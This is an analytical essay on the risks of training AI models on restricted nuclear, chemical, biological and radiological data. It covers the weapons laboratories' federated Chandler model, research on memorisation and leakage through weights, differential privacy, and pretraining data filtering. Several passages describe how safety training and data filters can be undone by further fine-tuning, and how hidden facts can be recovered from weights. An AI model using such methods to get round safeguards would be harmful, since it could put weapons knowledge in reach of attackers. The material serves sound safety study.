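# Training AI models on restricted nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological data: the risk and who controls it

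## Sensitive weapons data and what it means to train a model on it

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and refers to weapons of those four types and the materials and knowledge behind them. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret, and companies and laboratories keep some of it private. AI models have mostly learned from public text, but some institutions have begun training models on the withheld knowledge too, or plan to. The usual reason is that models trained only on public text are weak at specialist work. Siva Rajamanickam leads such a project at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, Rajamanickam complained that commercial models often fall short on the questions the laboratories need answered.

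The four fields differ considerably in how much of their knowledge is secret. Nuclear weapons began as a secret government project, and the states that own them still classify most information about their design. The basic science, however, is about eighty years old, according to the article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, and much of the top-level secrecy concerns America's most advanced weapons. For a group without state backing, getting nuclear material is probably a bigger obstacle than getting information. Lackner and Kara (2025) rank access to material first in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and most of it is kept in heavily guarded facilities.

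A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry routinely use such material and the science of radiation protection is open, so the secrets mostly concern where the material is and how its owners guard it. Biologists publish most of their findings because medicine and public health depend on them, and a paper on how a disease spreads can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Chemists also publish a great deal, though industry withholds much of its process knowledge and governments still classify records of old weapons programmes. The holder of withheld data therefore depends on the field. For nuclear data it is nearly always a government, while for biological data it may just as well be a company with unpublished experiments.

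### Five kinds of sensitive data

Restricted Data, with capitals, is the US legal category for information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, such as a drawing of a warhead component, and on special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). The label often follows a classification level, as in "Secret/Restricted Data", where "Secret" shows how much harm disclosure would do and "Restricted Data" shows the subject. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, opened a cloud computing environment for Restricted Data. The environment was the first to receive enterprise-wide authorisation for such data, and NNSA (2026) announced that it would house the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science.

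Governments also classify much information unrelated to the design of atomic weapons. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples. An intelligence estimate of another country's chemical stockpile would also fall into this category.

Controlled unclassified data is government information that is not classified but that law or policy still keeps from general release. Export-controlled engineering data is a common example, and a foreign researcher may need a licence to see it.

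Proprietary data belongs to a company or institution that has its own reasons to keep it private. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of a drug company's internal research reports. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weapons laboratories have moved their training software onto classified machines and used it on "proprietary" data. The label can mislead here because it leaves open whether the data is itself classified.

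Published data can also be hazardous when enough of it is gathered in one place. Licence applications, environmental reviews and court records contain a lot about civil nuclear facilities, and most of it is harmless on its own. Lackner and Kara organised two meetings in 2025 between AI companies and nuclear security experts. Participants generally saw the primary risk as a model gathering and processing material that is too vast and too technical for most people to use unaided. Some experts were less sure that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. These documents are public, so they are not restricted data even in the loose, lower-case sense that covers the other four kinds, and secrecy rules do little to control them.

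### How a model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. To compute the probabilities, it turns the text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold whatever the model retains from training.

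The weights are also a file that people can copy, carry or steal. One copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a talk on the weapons laboratories' joint project. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that when OpenAI delivered a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025, its representative came with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases.

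Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers start from random weights and feed the model an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was near one, and large if it was low. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold grammar, many facts and a fair amount of science. They hold nothing from after the text was collected, which for Meta's Llama 3 models means December 2023.

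Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a new body of text. Because the model has already been trained on language and general science, it needs far less text than a new one would. Carlson and colleagues first tried it on about two billion tokens of scientific preprints posted after Llama's cut-off date, then on the laboratories' own documents. Sandia's first share of those documents came to roughly 150 million tokens. The alternative is to build a model from scratch, as the company Atomic Canyon did for the nuclear industry. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that the company needed a supercomputer to do so.

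Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, to shape what a model does in a given field. One public chemistry dataset contains exercises in predicting reactions and the properties of compounds. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it has already learned, though the examples can also add new facts.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody writes out the right answer. The grader can be a person, software or a second language model. Carlson used a language model as the grader and found that the trained model performed better, but the method took much more computing. If the grader uses secret results to decide which attempts are good, its scores carry some of that information into the weights, even though the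 model never reads a secret document.

### Testing, retrieval and training

News reports tend to describe three different arrangements in the same words. Vox, for example, reports that a chatbot at Los Alamos has "access" to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, and later that the results of more than 1,000 past US nuclear tests have become "training data" for AI. The first claim is about what a model can read, and the second is about what has changed its weights. NNSA (2025) announced only that OpenAI's models were running on a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network, which does not establish whether anyone has altered their weights.

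Testing a model does not change its weights. Specialists with security clearance question a finished model and use their own knowledge to judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. They keep the secrets to themselves. NNSA has tested Anthropic's model Claude this way since April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, had been used in a top-secret environment. After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter that runs alongside Claude and flags worrying conversations. Under agreements announced in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security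 Testing*, US government evaluators can also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments.

Retrieval lets a model read documents when it answers a question. The documents are stored in searchable libraries outside the model, and each user can search only the libraries their clearance covers. Software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. In 2024, Microsoft set up a model for US intelligence agencies that could read secret files this way, on a cloud with no connection to the internet. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) described the model as static, meaning that it read files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, said that nobody wants a model to learn from its users' questions and then somehow reveal them.

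Training on restricted data changes a model's weights. The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on such data, and the weapons laboratories already train a shared model on their own data.

Retrieval protects secrets well, but it works only where the documents themselves are allowed to go. Carlson says this limits its use to the weapons laboratories, which cannot easily show one another their data sets and want to share the model without sharing the data. A trained model can carry knowledge to places where the files are not allowed. People who guard secrets see this same property as a defect. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that an assistant trained on all of an agency's secrets would end compartmentalisation, the rule that people see only what their work requires. Raymond's company prepares documents for retrieval systems, so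 it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument does follow from how model weights work.

### A canteen menu in all three arrangements

Suppose a laboratory stamps "secret" on a page that records that the canteen in Building 12 serves lentil soup on the second Tuesday of each month.

In a test, someone who has read the page asks the model what the canteen serves that day. The model was never trained on the page, so it guesses tomato, and the tester marks the answer wrong. The test doesn't change the model's weights, even if a careless tester types the whole page into the question. The text would then remain in any log of the conversation, though, and it would reach the weights if the developer later trained on that log.

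Under retrieval, the laboratory puts the page into a library. When an employee with access asks the question, the software finds the page and the model correctly answers "lentil". The model's weights are unchanged after the session. A colleague without access to that library asks the same question and gets the answer "tomato". If the laboratory deletes the page from the library, the model can no longer give anyone the correct answer. Copies may remain in temporary storage outside the model, so secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session closes.

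To train a model on the page, the laboratory adds it to the text for continued pretraining. When the model reaches the word "serves", it gives "lentil" a low probability, and the training program slightly adjusts billions of weights to make "lentil" a little more likely there. These changes remain even if the laboratory then shreds the page. The model may later recite the sentence word for word, which is called memorisation, or name the right soup in its own words. It may have learned only that Building 12 has a canteen. After one pass over one page among millions, it may well show no detectable trace of the page.

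No reliable method exists for removing what a model has learned from particular data, because training on that data changes the same weights that hold everything else. The laboratory can return to a copy of the weights saved before the training, but it then loses whatever else the model has learned since. Nor can it restrict the material to certain users, as a library can, because everyone allowed to query the model uses the same weights. The laboratory can filter the model's answers, but anyone who copies the weights gets what the model learned without the filter. The weapons laboratories treat the problem as unsolved. Sandia Lab News lists making sure that their model understands the data without memorising or reproducing it as future work.

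### The two questions in dispute

People disagree about whether training on restricted data gives a model a dangerous capability that public data would not. Those who fear it does argue that the withheld data contains exactly what public text lacks, and that training makes it available to anyone who can use or copy the model, and to the model itself if it acts on its own. Skeptics reply that getting materials and practical skill is a far bigger obstacle to building a weapon than getting information.

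The other question is who controls such a model. Defence and nuclear agencies intend to keep the data and the training inside secure facilities, under their own rules. Anthropic argues for a partnership in which government specialists test the models and advise, and the developer builds the safeguards. Critics trust neither party to judge its own risks. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report on the regulation of nuclear power, objects to AI companies and the Defense Department deciding how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and argues that this should be decided through open democratic deliberation.

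## How restricted data passes into a model's weights

The best-documented case of weapons laboratories training a model on their own data is Chandler, which Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore share. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the project's aim as models for "ND applications", Sandia's shorthand for nuclear deterrence. Modernising a weapon takes more than a decade, and the laboratories hope AI will shorten that considerably.

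Because the laboratories cannot easily share their documents, the team used federated training, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the weights. Sandia presents this as a way to protect the data. The files stay at each laboratory, but how well their contents are protected depends on how much the weights retain after training and how much of that someone else can extract.

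### How the laboratories trained Chandler

The team started with Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public, in versions with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Carlson reports that the team later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion. The models handle only text so far, so the team left out drawings and photographs.

The team first tested federated training on the two billion tokens of recent scientific preprints. Because these papers are public, the team could also put them all on one machine, train a model in the ordinary way, and compare it with the federated one. For the federated model, it split the papers evenly among the three laboratories, and Sandia's share was 709 million tokens. Sandia's own data initially came to 150 million tokens. Carlson gives no figures for Los Alamos and Livermore, but says the three laboratories contributed unequal amounts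 of their own data.

In each round of training, a server at Sandia sends the current weights to all three laboratories. Each laboratory trains the model on its own text, using the procedure for continued pretraining, and sends the changed weights back. The server then averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result to start the next round.

Take one weight out of the eight billion, and suppose it starts a round at 0.500. Training on Sandia's documents moves it to 0.530, Los Alamos's documents move it to 0.512, and Livermore's move it to 0.497. The average is 0.513, and all three laboratories start the next round with that number. Sandia's documents moved the weight by 0.030, and a third of that movement is now in the copy at Los Alamos, where nobody has seen the documents. (The usual version of the method gives more say to a site with more text, which would matter for the laboratories'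 unequal shares.)

In the rehearsal, the models went through the papers twice in eight rounds, so the laboratories averaged the models' weights about four times per pass. The 8-billion-weight model took 45 hours to train on all the papers at one site, 15 hours on Sandia's third of the papers, and 28 hours across the three laboratories. The 28 hours may include time spent queueing for a shared supercomputer.

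When Carlson spoke in June 2026, the federated run of the 70-billion-weight model and the evaluation of fine-tuning were still in progress. Runs also failed at large scale, partly because the server and the laboratories had to stay in constant contact even though each was busy for only a small part of the time. By September, Kotevska and colleagues described the workflow as ready for production. Neither account reports the comparison of quality that the rehearsal was for, though both give training speeds.

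Kotevska and colleagues describe a sister project in which researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on chemistry exercises across four other Department of Energy supercomputers. They split the exercises by subject, so that one site had chemical reactions and another had the properties of compounds. Over eight rounds, the shared model's loss on unseen exercises fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 69%, up from 25%. The shared model also did better than any model trained at a single site, so federated training does carry knowledge from one site to another.

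### Whether the laboratory data was classified

The public record doesn't settle whether the Chandler prototype was trained on classified data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain "AI models with our classified datasets", but that is about a future need. The same article describes the prototype's data only as unique datasets that the laboratories cannot easily share, and Carlson calls the data proprietary.

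Kotevska and colleagues come closest to documenting training on classified text. Their workflow now runs on classified machines, and an appendix to their paper notes that outsiders cannot reproduce "the classified portion" of the work. It seems likely that some classified text was used in training, but a classified machine can also process unclassified text, and the phrase may refer to the machines. The cloud that NNSA opened for Restricted Data is no better evidence, since the announcement lists simulation and data analytics among its uses and does not mention training models. The training program adjusts the weights in the same way whether or not the text is classified.

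### Passages, skills and inferences

A model can acquire three different things from its training data: memorised passages, general skill, and facts inferred from scattered hints. To illustrate the difference, suppose a laboratory trains a model on ten thousand delivery notes from its van service, each giving a date, a load, a starting point, a destination and a driving time.

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word when given the beginning. For example, when someone types the start of a driver's note from last March, the model completes it with "fourteen folding chairs, Gate 2 to Building 40, eleven minutes", just as the driver wrote it.

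Someone else asks how long a van would need for a trip that no driver has made, and the model gives a sensible answer because it has learned how long journeys on this site generally take. The model would still have this general skill if the laboratory had left out any one of the notes.

A third person asks where Building 40 is. No note gives its location, but the notes contain driving times to it from five gates, and only one spot on the site fits all five, on the far side of the reservoir. If the model answers "behind the reservoir", it has inferred the location from those times. A security officer who searches the notes for a statement of the location won't find one, and an officer who reviewed each note separately before training would probably have seen no reason to withhold any of them.

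Even memorisation is harder to recognise than it looks. A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen them in training, or it may have done the multiplication. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the same kind of text. What counts as memorised is the extra information that the trained model has about one particular text:

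memorised bits = log₂ (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

The count of memorised bits is zero if the trained model gives the text no higher a probability than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model, which captures the general patterns of delivery notes, gives the word "fourteen" a probability of 1 in 64 at that point in the note, and the trained model gives it 1 in 2. The trained model's probability is 32 times as high, so it has memorised 5 bits about that word.

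The evidence on inference from hints goes back to *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether removing a dangerous fact from the training data is enough if hints about it remain. In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with labels like "City 50337", which stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each hidden city had 5,045 statements, none of which named it. All the known cities in them were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

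The researchers then asked the model directly what City 50337 was. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. It could also use the answer to choose between foods from the right country and its neighbours, giving the right food an average probability of 57%, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about food.

The same team put the statements into the model's prompt, up to 200 at a time, without letting it reason in writing. The model essentially failed the city task this way. At least under those conditions, training let it combine evidence that it could not combine from its prompt. Retrieval may still allow this kind of inference. GPT-3.5 was weak at using information in its prompt, GPT-4 did better from prompts in early trials, and current models can reason at length over retrieved documents.

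The models struggled, however, to state more complicated arithmetic functions after seeing only their inputs and outputs. When the data mixed two functions and named neither, the models beat chance but did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time would make this kind of inference in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning is far more complex. That judgement is more than two years old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team used to compare them, so I expect newer models to do better still, though the comparison could not isolate the effect of size. The team also successfully repeated one of its tasks on Llama 3, the model family that Chandler comes from.

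The experiment used data built around the hidden fact, whereas in a laboratory's archive the relevant hints lie among millions of irrelevant sentences. But the archive's documents are all about the same few subjects, and they repeatedly refer to the same parts, sites and projects by name or code word. Like "City 50337", a code word gives the model one label to which it can attach many hints.

### How much a model can hold

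A model's size may limit how much of a laboratory's data it can memorise. Morris and colleagues measured this limit in small models, which they trained from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it better by memorising it, and the data's total information content is known exactly. The team gave each model larger and larger datasets until the amount it memorised stopped rising, and took that plateau as the model's capacity.

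The capacity grew roughly in line with the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 bits for models trained at half precision (16 bits per stored number) and 3.83 bits at full precision (32 bits), so doubling the space for each number added little capacity. Individual models ranged from under 3 to over 4 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each token (2^17 is about 131,000). Sandia's 150 million tokens therefore contain at most about 2.6 billion bits, roughly one-eleventh of what the model could hold.

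But the 3.6 figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits when models had to memorise random labels. The table applies each figure to the three sizes of Llama that the laboratories used.

| Model size | At 0.8 bits per weight | At 2 bits per weight | At 3.6 bits per weight |
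|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.8 billion bits | 2 billion bits | 3.6 billion bits |
| 8 billion weights | 6.4 billion bits | 16 billion bits | 29 billion bits |
| 70 billion weights | 56 billion bits | 140 billion bits | 252 billion bits |

Only the smallest model may be too small to store 2.6 billion bits, and even it probably has enough room, because 17 bits per token is a maximum that applies to random text. Much of any real document is predictable. If Llama already gave the right next token a typical probability of 1 in 8, each token would contain only 3 bits of new information, and Sandia's whole set would come to 450 million bits.

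So the models' size gives no protection. But the calculation sets only an upper limit on what Chandler could have stored from Sandia's data, and there are several reasons to think it stored much less. Morris and colleagues' models started untrained, while Llama's weights were already full of what it had learned from trillions of tokens of public text. New material has to share that space or displace something else.

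How much a model stores also depends on how many times it sees the data. The laboratories' rehearsal made two passes over its data, while the capacity experiments ran for a million training steps, or roughly 250 passes over the largest dataset. Even after that, the model in one closely examined case had stored little more than half of what it stored from smaller datasets.

Real text also contains shared patterns that a model can learn instead of memorising individual texts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages rather than random tokens, the models memorised individual texts until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned shared patterns as the amount of data grew. With the largest datasets, people could extract training texts no more often than texts the model had never seen. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates before training. A laboratory archive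 presumably repeats the same paragraphs across many drafts, and each repeat gives a model another chance to memorise them.

An experiment on finished models supports the same conclusion. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a model while leaving the original weights alone. On one 1.5-billion-weight model, the adapter stored 2 bits per weight. On several smaller models, the adapters had room to store data from the largest dataset but stored nothing measurable within the time allowed. They learned the data's general patterns, but no single sequence well enough to count as memorized.

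These figures offer little reassurance about secrets, because totals and averages don't show which pages a model has memorised. If Chandler had memorised 0.1% of Sandia's data, that would still be 150,000 tokens, or around 300 pages. A secret can also be much shorter than a page: the location of Building 40 takes up a few dozen bits at most. The calculation also leaves out anything Chandler could infer without having memorised it.

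### Whether sharing only the weights protects the data

Sandia's first article on Chandler described the prototype as proof that a shared model is possible "while protecting each laboratory's unique data", and Sandia News' *AI and Computing* repeats this claim. In May 2026, Sandia staff gave a talk on the subject at an AI fair in Washington. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) described the talk's subject as models "that keep NNSA data secure".

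Federation offers some protection. An intruder at Los Alamos cannot copy Sandia's files, because they were never there, and nobody had to build one large store of all three laboratories' secrets. But the weights themselves can leak, and Kotevska and colleagues, two of whom work on Chandler at Sandia, write that federation "reduces data movement but not risk".

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested whether averaging removes the details of any one site's data and leaves general knowledge, as many researchers had assumed. They had four simulated organisations fine-tune a shared model on emails, social media comments or legal cases over 60 rounds, using each text only once. They then gave the shared model the first four-fifths of individual training texts and compared its continuations with the originals.

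An 8-billion-weight Llama trained on emails continued 0.4% of the texts almost perfectly in the first ten rounds and about 1.5% in the last ten. Larger models leaked more, from 1.0% for the 1-billion-weight model to 2.0% for one with 13 billion. People also checked by hand the names, dates, phone numbers and similar details in the best 30% of the reconstructions. After the last round, the 8-billion-weight model had got 44 out of 118 right. Each of the three laboratories would see every round's version of the shared model, so it could recover more than someone who has only one version.

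The test made the attack easier by giving the attacker most of each text. The emails also came from the collapsed energy company Enron and have been public for many years, so Llama's earlier training data may have included some of them. But prior exposure can't explain why the models leaked considerably more after the federated training than before it.

Federation may not make leaks rarer. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear evidence that it reduces memorisation. They trained a 3-billion-weight model once on pooled data and once across three sites, then counted how often the opening of one training text led the model to produce something close to a text in the training data, including paraphrases. The federated model did this slightly less often on summaries (0.43% against 0.56%),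 but more often on dialogue (3.99% against 3.42%) and question answering (2.92% against 2.15%). An older study had found a reduction, but it measured whether models repeated odd phrases that the researchers had planted, not ordinary training text.

They also measured leaks within a site separately from leaks between sites, which matter most for the weapons laboratories. In question answering, a model prompted with an opening from one site's data produced another site's text 0.8% of the time and the same site's text 1.5% of the time. In dialogue, the rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, though some of those matches may be coincidence because conversations resemble one another. Even a 1% leak rate between sites would break the rule that people see only what their work requires.

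Weights can also reveal the subject of the training data, even if the model never reproduces the text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to pick matching documents from a large public collection. A news classifier trained on those documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real training data. Chandler's starting weights are public, so anyone who obtained the trained weights could make the same comparison. The public collection contains no close match for a secret document, so the method would be more likely to reveal which subjects a laboratory works on than what it has found out.

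The existence of a document can also be sensitive. In the capacity study, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues could sometimes tell very reliably whether a text was in the training data even when they could not get the model to reproduce any of it. This becomes easier as the dataset gets smaller relative to the model, and 150 million tokens is very small for a model with 8 billion weights. They studied models trained from scratch, so their exact numbers don't carry over to Chandler.

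All of these experiments used fine-tuning or small models, and none used a weapons laboratory's documents. Kotevska and colleagues list among the unsolved problems measuring how much shared weights leak at full scale and tracing a leak to the participant responsible. In one of their demonstrations, they hid a different mark in each participant's copy of a model and traced leaks almost perfectly, but the test had only ten participants and used a standard set of small images. They write that the laboratories currently manage the remaining risk with surrounding controls and with reviews before anything leaves a site. Chandler therefore does keep each laboratory's files secure, as claimed, but whether the contents of those files can leak through the shared weights is untested. The experiments elsewhere suggest that some would.

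### Differential privacy and its cost

Encryption protects the weights in transit, and a related technique can hide each site's contribution from the server that averages the weights. Neither changes what the finished model retains from its training data. The standard way to reduce that is differential privacy. During training, the program limits how far any single example can move the weights and then adds random noise, so that the finished model would have been nearly the same without that example.

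The guarantee is a precise one. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the record would make no difference at all, and the model could learn nothing from the data. At ε = 3 the record can make a given outcome up to 20 times more likely, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times.

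The noise greatly reduces performance. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the smallest of the models the laboratories used. The fine-tuned model scored 0.90 at sorting news stories into topics without the noise, and 0.75 at ε = 3. On a harder test, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.46, and guessing among the three answers would give about 0.33. Weakening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised the scores only to 0.77 and 0.48.

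In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google describes a 1-billion-weight model that it trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining, because private fine-tuning leaves the original training data exposed. That exposure matters less for Chandler, whose original training data was Meta's and not the laboratories'. VaultGemma still performs worse than comparable models without the protection, although its developers argue that the gap can shrink. After private fine-tuning at ε = 3, it scored 0.83 on the news stories, better than Llama, but only 0.36 on the sentence test.

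Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off in federated training. Differential privacy and penalising large changes to the weights both cut leakage substantially, but they also made the models learn less. Training only a small adapter kept leakage low in the 1-billion and 3-billion-weight models, but those models had barely learned the data, and the 13-billion-weight model leaked anyway. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory point out that when several partners train a model together, traditional methods apply the strictest partner's requirements to everyone, which can add excessive noise. They have developed a method that treats groups of partners differently. Kotevska and colleagues caution that such improvements have so far worked in controlled settings and not on large deployed systems.

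Differential privacy also seems poorly suited to weapons secrets, because it protects individual records and a secret may appear in hundreds of documents. It was designed for data such as hospital records, where each patient is one record and the hospital wants to learn the general pattern without revealing any one patient. The guarantee weakens each time a fact is repeated. For a fact that appears in ten records, the factor of 20 at ε = 3 becomes 20 to the tenth power, or about ten trillion. The laboratories could instead protect each site's data as a single unit, but with only three sites the noise would have to hide a third of the participants.

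Inference from scattered hints is a problem for the same reason. A model could identify City 50337 from the 5,045 statements about it without depending much on any one of them, and differential privacy allows that kind of learning by design.

The laboratories want a model that understands the data without reproducing it. That would work for delivery notes, which nobody needs the model to recite, but it would not protect a secret method. A model that understands the method can disclose it by explaining it in its own words, even if it never repeats a sentence from the file.

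## How much training data changes what a model can do

No one has publicly reported training a model on weapons secrets and measuring what it could then do. The closest evidence comes from researchers who changed how much hazardous public material a model trained on, kept the rest of the training as constant as they could, and tested the resulting model. Most of them removed material, while OpenAI added some.

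These experiments are concerned with capability, meaning what a model can reliably do when someone makes a serious attempt to get its best work. Capability differs from knowledge, which is the information in the weights, and from willingness to answer. Suppose the owner of a faulty harmonium asks three models what is wrong with it. The first can recite the repair manual but picks the wrong fault. The second never saw the manual in training but finds the fault once the owner pastes in the right page. The third could also find the fault, but its developer has trained it to decline questions about harmoniums.

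Test scores easily mix up what a model knows with whether it will answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training that included rewards for answering, it scored higher than the human experts. A score can rise this much without the model learning any biology.

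### Taking hazardous text out

The fullest public test of removing hazardous training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text with documents on hazardous biology removed, repeating a little of the remaining text to keep the total the same.

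The filter first searched the training text for telltale terms, which a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A slower program, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 chips and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

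A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Much of that material was probably harmless, since the slower program let through nearly half of the flagged documents when it was used in the final stage.

The team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The test can partly be passed without that knowledge, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored below the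 unfiltered model, but not as low as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filter's main advantage was that it made the missing knowledge harder to train back in. The team tried to do this with about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over roughly 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best of the added safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. The likely reason is that added safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has little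 of that knowledge in its weights.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter takes under $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is obtaining that text. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to put together, and they are only a stand-in for hazardous material.

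A weapons laboratory doesn't face that obstacle, because its archive already contains the text. Sandia's first contribution to Chandler was 150 million tokens, half the size of the set that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to undo the effects of their filter.

### What a filtered model can still do

The filtered models could still use hazardous text given to them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both supplied the text and retrained the model.

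So the filter removed knowledge but not the ability to read a difficult text and answer questions about it. A model trained only on public text could therefore still help someone understand secret documents they had obtained. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this ability. A developer could filter a model's training data, then supply the sensitive material through retrieval only to users it trusts.

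The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to reduce their knowledge of the subject further, but their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A higher test score after training on new material is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned its content.

Filtering also works better for removing facts than for preventing toxic language. Other researchers who filtered toxic language out of the training data found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into using it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxic language requires no precise information and can be learned from anywhere in the training text, while a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, the choice of documents matters most for material such as weapons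 data.

### Smaller effects and finer filters

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a filter covering all four CBRN fields and found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text, one filtered and one not. The filtered model answered 30.8% of hazardous questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. That small margin over chance suggests the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. The weapons questions covered only biology and chemistry, so the result gives no direct evidence about nuclear data.

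Choosing which documents to remove from training data is difficult. The program that best recognised hazardous documents in a trial did not help as a second check on the real training text. Models trained on text it had filtered scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues think the real documents may have been too different from the trial ones, which language models had written. A classification officer faces a similar problem, because the documents that look sensitive are not always the ones a model learns most from.

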